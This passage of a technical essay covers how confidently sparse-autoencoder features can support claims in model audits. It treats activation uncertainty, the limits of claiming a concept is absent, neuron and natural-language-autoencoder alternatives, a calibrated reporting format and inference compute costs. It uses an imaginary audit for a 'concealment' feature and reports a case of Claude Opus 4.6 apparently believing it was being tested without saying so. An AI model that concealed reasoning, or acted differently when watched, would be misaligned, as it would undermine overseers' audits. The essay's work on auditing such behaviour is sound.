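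Standard benchmarks are a weak check on such claims. On artificial data, Chanin found that the score for removing a misleading association from a classifier ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Even the better benchmarks are noisy. On the layer of Gemma 2 2B that BeFOND used, scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.4 percentage points for one-feature probing, or 0.8 points for five-feature probing, to be reliably different. By that standard, BeFOND's 0.3-point lead over BatchTopK with five features could be noise. Repeated runs would reveal this noise, but activation probabilities wouldn't, since it comes from the benchmark.

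### "This concept is absent"

An auditor can't show that a model concealed nothing just by finding a low activation probability for one feature, because the dictionary may have split the relevant concept across several features. If 20 features each have a 1% probability of being active, the probability that at least one is active lies between 1% and 20%, depending on how their activations are related. The same problem arises over many tokens. If one feature has a 0.1% probability of being active on each of 1,000 tokens, the probability that it was never active is 37% if the tokens are independent, and could be as high as 99.9% if they aren't.

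The feature might also be inactive when the concept is present. Suppose concealment occurs in 10% of conversations and its feature is active in 46.7% of those, the rate at which the rare features survived paraphrasing in Huang and colleagues' test on new texts. Even if the feature is never active without concealment, finding it inactive lowers the probability of concealment only from 10% to 5.6%.

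Finally, the concept may be in the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a way to test how much an SAE loses. They replace a layer's activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how well the language model then predicts text. With unlimited evaluation text, their upper bound on the original model's loss becomes

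$$R(M) \le R(\text{with SAE}) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction. The last term allows for inputs that need features outside a pool collected in advance, where $\eta$ is how often such inputs occur and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss. The SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, which is 16.97 bits for Llama 3 8B.

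| Layer of Llama 3 8B | Loss with SAE | Change in loss | Allowance for missing features | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 |

Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 fail and the later ones pass. The damage at layer 4 is severe. With the reconstruction in place, the model's top prediction matched the original less than 1% of the time. But the bound effectively counts the reconstruction error twice, since the loss with the SAE already includes it. Layer 16 fails by only 0.08 bits and might pass with a larger pool. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also applied a TopK rule to every SAE, whatever rule it was trained with, which may explain some of the damage. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2.

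Passing the test means little, because beating uniform guessing is easy and the test doesn't examine what any feature means. Failing is more informative, because if an SAE loses most of what the model needs to predict text, its inactive features are poor evidence that a concept is absent. Activation probabilities wouldn't reveal this problem, since they compare active sets with one another, and all of those sets may reconstruct the vector badly.

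### Abstention and false precision

Activation probabilities let an auditor report that it is unclear whether a feature is active. With calibrated probabilities, the auditor could report features above 95% as active, those below 5% as inactive and the rest as undecided, and expect to be wrong about at most 5% of each reported group. In the audit, all 1,000 tokens would be undecided. Labeling every token active or inactive would mislabel half of them on average, and an on/off list wouldn't show this. Probabilities also show when two features are competing explanations for the same evidence, which is lost if only the selected feature is reported.

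Readers may mistake a precise probability from a wrong model for a measurement. In earlier examples, a wrong noise variance or a missing feature was enough to produce a probability of 95% or more. A mean-field method would give about 98% to one of the two features in the audit, which is worse than an on/off label because other people may use the figure in further calculations. The abstention rule would also fail, because it relies on uncertain cases having intermediate probabilities.

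For now, I think the objection rules out publishing a single activation probability as if it were established, but not publishing a range. An auditor can recompute the probability with several plausible priors and noise levels, and reporting "between 10% and 50%" is still more honest than reporting "active". The auditor can also report that a vector fits two features equally well, since that doesn't depend on how common the features are, though it does depend on the dictionary being correct.

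### Neurons and written explanations

All of this assumes that dictionary features are worth making claims about. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in 2026 that researchers should study a network's own neurons instead. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that neurons mostly combine related things. It estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, but warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations you count and what counts as one job.

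Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.

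If neurons are the right unit, activation probabilities lose most of their purpose. The network computes each neuron's activation exactly, so there is no hidden active set to infer. You only have to decide how strong an activation must be to matter. The other three claims remain as hard to support as before. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description such as "mentions Colorado" would separate a neuron's passages from random ones even if the neuron responded to only some mentions of Colorado. Ma and colleagues' counterexamples would be a harder test. It would still be difficult to conclude that a concept spread over many neurons is absent.

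Anthropic has moved toward explaining activations in text. Its article *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that tools such as SAEs are useful but "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns an activation vector into a short text and another turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the explanations recover 60% to 80% of the variance. The explanations aren't limited to a fixed list of features, and they helped Anthropic find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so.

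The explanations also contain false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test on a smaller model, quotes accuracy figures for Anthropic's version on Opus 4.6 of 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for details. The outside researchers then trained a version that started from deliberately false explanations. It recovered 68% of the variance, against 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is true.

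Written explanations need probabilities at least as much as features do, and some of those probabilities would be easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. You could group claims by how often they recur and count how many in each group match the input text, which would give the frequencies needed for a calibration test. This works for claims about the input text, but there is again no independent answer for checking claims about the model's unstated beliefs.

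Researchers who use neurons or written explanations instead still need to say how uncertain their claims are. Using neurons removes only the uncertainty about which units are active, and written explanations replace that uncertainty with uncertainty about whether the explanation is true.

### What to report

A calibrated report of a feature claim should state:

- **The feature.** Name the model, layer and dictionary, and say how often other training runs learned the feature.
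- **Whether it was active.** Give the activation probability, its range under other plausible priors and noise levels, and any features that compete with it. Say how the inference method did on artificial data with known active sets.
- **How often.** Give an expected count with an error bar, and say how the calculation treats related tokens.
- **What it stands for.** On new text, give the share of active cases where the concept is present and the share of the concept's occurrences that the feature detects. Include paraphrases and near misses.
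- **What it does.** Describe the intervention, its size and the measured effect, with the effect of random features for comparison. If nobody intervened, say so.
- **What might be missing.** For a claim of absence, give the detection rate on examples known to contain the concept and the damage that the SAE's reconstruction does to the model's predictions.

For the imaginary audit, with the label's reliability borrowed from the earlier example, the report might read:

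> On 1,000 tokens in 20 conversations, either the concealment feature or the fiction feature was almost certainly active, but we can't tell which. If the two features are equally common, we expect the concealment feature to be active on 500 tokens (300 to 700 if the same features stay active throughout each conversation). If the concealment feature is much rarer, the expected number could be 100. When the concealment feature is active, concealment is present in about 60% of cases. We haven't tested whether the feature affects the model's answers.

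## What it costs at the size of current dictionaries

The largest dictionary BeFOND learned for Gemma 2 2B has 524,288 features for activation vectors of 2,304 numbers. At this size, some of the inference methods described earlier need only slightly more computation than an ordinary SAE, and others need thousands of times as much.

### Counting the work

An SAE's encoder has one weight for each pairing of an activation dimension with a feature. With 2,304 dimensions and 524,288 features, computing every feature's score for one token takes about 1.2 billion multiply-adds. The dictionary has as many entries as the encoder and takes up 4.8 GB in 32-bit numbers.

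Explaining away also depends on the overlap between every pair of features. A full table of overlaps has 524,288², or about 2.7 × 10¹¹, entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the table takes up 1.1 terabytes, nearly eight times the memory of an NVIDIA H200, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres.

BeFOND avoids the table by computing

$$D^\top (x - Dq)$$

from right to left. It first builds the average reconstruction $Dq$, then compares what is left of $x$ with every feature. Each of the two multiplications takes 1.2 billion multiply-adds, so one inference step takes about 2.4 billion per token. Using the table would take over a hundred times as many. Ten steps take 24 billion, about twenty times as much as a one-pass encoder.

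Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and does roughly one multiply-add per parameter for each token. Ten BeFOND steps at one layer therefore take about nine times as much arithmetic as running the whole language model.

Storage is also a problem. Storing all 524,288 probabilities for each of a million tokens takes about a terabyte in 16-bit numbers. A TopK SAE with 64 active features per token stores only the positions and strengths of those features, which takes about 0.4 GB for the same million tokens.

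| Features | Overlap table | Multiply-adds per step and token | All probabilities for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.1 GB | 75 million | 33 GB |
| 65,536 | 17 GB | 300 million | 131 GB |
| 524,288 | 1.1 TB | 2.4 billion | 1.05 TB |
| 16 million | 1,000 TB | 74 billion | 32 TB |

The last row uses the GPT-4 autoencoder's number of features but assumes the same 2,304 activation dimensions as the other rows. Many dictionaries are much smaller. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, trained for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The overlap table for even the larger size fits on one GPU.

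Keeping only each feature's 100 nearest neighbours would shrink the table to 52 million overlaps, but it would miss most of the small overlaps, whose effects add up. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/48. If 64 other features are active at equal strength, together they typically change one feature's score by √64/48, or a sixth of that strength.

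### BeFOND's training time

For a batch of $B$ tokens and $T$ inference steps, BeFOND's inference takes on the order of $T B M N$ multiply-adds, where $M$ is the number of activation dimensions and $N$ the number of features. Training also updates the dictionary and occasionally refits the prior. Vafaii and colleagues derived a formula for the dictionary update, so they don't have to store the inference steps and compute gradients back through them.

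The dictionary update contains the inverse of an $N \times N$ matrix, which would be as large as the overlap table. BeFOND never builds this matrix. Because the matrix is an average over the batch, multiplying by it requires only the batch's probabilities, which take up about 8.6 GB for 4,096 tokens. A solver approximates the update by repeating this multiplication. Multiplying the whole dictionary by the matrix once takes about $2BMN$ multiply-adds, as much as an inference step for the entire batch, so the solver could easily account for much of the training time.

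Vafaii and colleagues timed about one million training tokens on eight H200s. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Features | BeFOND | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Mean-field with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 33.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 65,536 | 119.0 | 9.2 | 10.7 | 10.2 |
| 131,072 | 234.7 | 17.9 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| 524,288 | 989.3 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 78.3 |

All four methods scale roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Each figure comes from a single run and leaves out data preparation and evaluation.

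The mean-field model was only 12% slower than BatchTopK at the largest size, even though it runs 20 inference steps per token, which should take several times as much arithmetic. It ran in JAX instead of PyTorch, so these times depend heavily on the implementation. They also suggest that iterative inference can run fast and that much of BeFOND's extra time comes from something else. That may be its dictionary update, or the fact that it varies the number of inference steps at random during training, up to 100.

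BeFOND trains more slowly per token than BatchTopK but needs fewer tokens. At the measured speeds and the largest size, training BeFOND on its 50 million tokens would take about 14 hours on eight H200s. BatchTopK would take about one hour on the same number of tokens, and six and a half days on 8 billion, as many as Gemma Scope used.

On one-feature probing, BeFOND needs fewer tokens than BatchTopK, but this doesn't save computing time. BeFOND matched Gemma Scope after about 6 million tokens, which take an hour and 40 minutes at the measured speed. BatchTopK came within 0.1 percentage points of Gemma Scope after its full 50 million tokens, which take less time than BeFOND's 6 million.

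The case for BeFOND is stronger on RAVEL, where it clearly beat Gemma Scope. Training on Gemma Scope's 8 billion tokens at BatchTopK's speed would take 11 times as long as BeFOND's whole training run. An ordinary SAE therefore seems unlikely to match BeFOND on RAVEL just by training for longer, although Gemma Scope also differs in its activation rule and data preparation.

A lab trains a dictionary once but runs inference on every token it later analyses. For a monitor that processes all of a model's traffic, using twenty times as much compute for inference would eventually outweigh any compute saved in training.

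### Matching pursuit and other iterative encoders

Matching pursuit builds a code one feature at a time. It picks the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on what is left until the error is small enough. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure as an SAE's encoder. It produces a single best code without probabilities, but the results show what an encoder can achieve with more computation.

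In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained such SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B that BeFOND used, with about 32,000 features and 300 million tokens. Without a limit on the number of picks, training could easily take over 100 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE. Limits of 300 and 400 picks reduced this to about 24 hours. A version that always makes exactly 85 picks trained more than three times faster than that and reconstructed slightly better.

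Each pick takes as much arithmetic as a pass through an ordinary encoder, because it compares every feature with the new remainder. The picks also have to happen one after another, so a GPU can't run them in parallel. With 524,288 features, 85 picks would take about 100 billion multiply-adds per token, four times as many as ten BeFOND steps.

The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same number of active features. But they did worse at probing with one or 16 features, and they had more feature absorption, in which a broad feature stays off because a narrower one partly replaces it. Chanin doesn't recommend them as a first choice for interpretability, though he warns that his comparison wasn't rigorous. These results and BeFOND's suggest that extra encoder computation helps only if the dictionary learned with it is also better.

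Matching pursuit can also speed up training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from stored activation vectors, adding the vectors that matching pursuit reconstructs worst with the existing dictionary. This takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train an SAE, and it worked for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a single consumer GPU. ITDA usually performs somewhat worse than an SAE.

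Adding a hidden layer, as O'Neill and colleagues did, can improve an encoder with less computation. At the size considered here, a hidden layer of 2,304 units would add only 5 million multiply-adds to the encoder's 1.2 billion. With 9,216 units, the encoder would take four times as much arithmetic as the one-pass version, because every hidden unit connects to every feature.

### How the inference methods compare

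The next table applies the same arithmetic to each method. It counts multiply-adds for one token with a known dictionary.

| Method | Multiply-adds | Relative to encoder | Main loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 1.2 billion | 1 | Can't fully account for overlap |
| Truncated EM, 10 candidates, at most 5 active | 1.2 billion | 1 | Rules out most active sets |
| Gibbs sampling on 500 candidates, 3,000 sweeps | 2.2 billion | 2 | Misses features outside the candidates |
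| Mean-field updates, 10 steps | 24 billion | 20 | Treats features as independent |
| Gibbs sampling on all features, 3,000 sweeps | 3.6 trillion | 3,000 | May miss explanations in a short run |

All these requirements grow in proportion to the size of the dictionary if the other settings stay fixed. Sampling can't keep them fixed, because a larger dictionary usually has rarer features, which can require more sweeps. In the earlier near-duplicate example, rarer features raised the number of sweeps needed from about 50 to over 100,000.

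Statisticians have greatly reduced the computation needed for each round of sampling. *Scalable Spike-and-Slab* (Biswas, Mackey and Meng, 2022) uses a sampler that draws all the strengths together, which requires a matrix that sums over every feature. Earlier versions rebuilt this matrix in every round, which took about $M^2N$ multiply-adds, or 2.8 trillion here. The new version corrects the previous matrix for the few features that have just switched on or off. The rest of the round takes about $2MN$ multiply-adds, the same as a BeFOND step.

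Biswas and colleagues measured a fiftyfold speedup on genetic data with about 2,000 observations and 100,000 variables, which is close in size to the problem for one token. Their prior uses a narrow Gaussian instead of an exact spike. Their sampler also draws switches and strengths in separate steps, which can make it move slowly between active sets, so faster rounds may not be enough.

Another approach is to spend more of the updates on promising features. *A Symmetric Random Scan Collapsed Gibbs Sampler for Fully Bayesian Variable Selection* (2026) picks variables at random to update, favouring those the data support. This doesn't bias the final answer as long as every variable keeps some chance of being updated, but a short run may never update a feature that looked unpromising at first.

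### Rare features and pairs of features

More compute can't make up for having too few examples of a feature. With 64 active features per token, the average feature in a dictionary of this size is active about 6,000 times in 50 million tokens. A feature active on 4 tokens in a million appears only 200 times in those 50 million tokens, and 24 times in the first 6 million.

Under the noise assumption from the section on learning the dictionary, the typical error in such a feature's column is 7% after 200 examples and 20% after 24, compared with 0.6% after 8 billion tokens. BeFOND's learning rule moves rare columns faster, but it can't extract more information than the examples contain. Its small token budget may therefore work better for the concepts in benchmarks than for the rare ones an auditor might look for.

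Storing the dependence between features is harder than computing it. A dictionary of this size has 137 billion pairs of features, and recording how likely each pair is to be active together would take 275 GB for a single token. The planned extension of BeFOND to pairs could therefore cover only a small selection of them.

A small selection of feature pairs should be enough for most tokens. If only 100 features are plausible, they form 4,950 pairs, which take about 10 KB. You could also store 100 sampled active sets, which take about 26 KB per token if each set has 64 features. Samples would preserve dependence among three or more features too, so an auditor could use them to estimate the probability that at least one feature in a group was active.

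### Shortlisting candidate features

The most developed way to reduce computation is to shortlist features with a quick rule, as truncated EM does. Sheikh and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16 to 1,024 features and found that computing time eventually grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. When separating mixed signals, they could shorten the list considerably and still get accurate results. But those signals had perpendicular features and no noise, so a quick rule was unlikely to choose wrongly.

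They also got up to a tenfold speedup by grouping inputs with the same shortlist and sharing calculations between them. This would probably help much less with 524,288 features, because two tokens would rarely have the same ten candidates.

*Select-and-Sample for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* replaces the list of combinations with Gibbs sampling on the shortlisted features. This removes the limit on how many features can be active together, which was the main obstacle to using truncated EM with 64 active features. The method removed noise from images as well as standard approaches did, and it scaled to larger dictionaries than earlier methods that kept several competing explanations.

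The operation count looks promising for language models too. Scoring all 524,288 features takes 1.2 billion multiply-adds, and computing the overlaps among the best 500 takes another 0.3 billion. Each sweep then takes at most 250,000, so 3,000 sweeps take at most 0.75 billion. The total is slightly less than one BeFOND step takes. Each token's updates still have to run in sequence, but a GPU could process many tokens in parallel.

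The main risk is still that neighbours of a strong feature fill the list and leave out a weak but active one. This is less likely with 500 places than with ten. You could also subtract the SAE's reconstruction and score every feature again on what is left, which would take another 1.2 billion multiply-adds.

A trained model can also select features by predicting which ones are relevant to each input. *GP-select* (2014) trained such a model, which chose 5 of 10 features in artificial tests. For spike-and-slab sparse coding, only a flexible nonlinear predictor led to the correct parameters, so an SAE's own encoder may not be the best selector.

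Inference may not need to score every feature. *Sublinear Variational Optimization of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) fitted mixtures with up to billions of parameters, using computation that grew more slowly than the number of data points times the number of components. It suggests the idea would probably transfer to other models. However, a sparse code has to find the right combination of features for each data point, whereas a mixture assigns each point to one component.

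None of these shortlisting methods appears to have been tested on language-model activations.

### Storing fewer probabilities

Most activation probabilities are close to zero, so storing them all seems wasteful. If 99.7% were below 1%, as in the model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained, a dictionary of 524,288 features would have about 1,600 probabilities of at least 1% per token. Storing only those, with their positions, would take about 9 GB for a million tokens instead of a terabyte. Recording probabilities above 99% as "on" could save more space.

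The discarded probabilities can still add up. Half a million features with an average probability of 0.01% contribute 50 expected active features per token. A feature that is normally active on 4 tokens in a million could also become 2,000 times more likely and still fall below 1%. To keep expected counts correct, you could store the total discarded probability for each feature and for each token, which takes only a few megabytes for a million tokens. For rare features that matter to an audit, it would be safer to keep every value.

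Storing probabilities as log-odds avoids a rounding problem. The usual 16-bit format rounds a probability of 99.99% to exactly 100%, and a single wrong prediction at 100% makes the log score infinite.

Nobody seems to have tried storing only mid-range probabilities for language-model features.

### Refining only some tokens

A lab could run an ordinary SAE on every token and use slower inference only where it is unclear which features are active. If 5% of tokens needed ten BeFOND steps, the average compute per token would be only about twice that of the SAE alone, plus the compute needed to find those tokens.

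The difficult part is finding the ambiguous tokens. Flagging every token with a feature close to the cutoff would select nearly every token, since Baker and Li found that the scores on either side of a TopK cutoff were usually almost equal. Better signs of ambiguity might be two overlapping features with similar scores, or an unusually large reconstruction error. But an encoder can also select the wrong features without any sign of ambiguity, and those tokens would not be refined. You could estimate how often this happens by refining a random sample of the unflagged tokens. This approach also appears to be untested on language models.

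An auditor who already knows which tokens matter doesn't have this problem. For the 1,000 ambiguous tokens in the earlier audit, 3,000 rounds of the sampler by Biswas and colleagues would take about 7 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds. That is about 12 minutes at 10 trillion multiply-adds a second, which is well below the peak speed of an H200. A hundred times as many rounds would still take less than a day.
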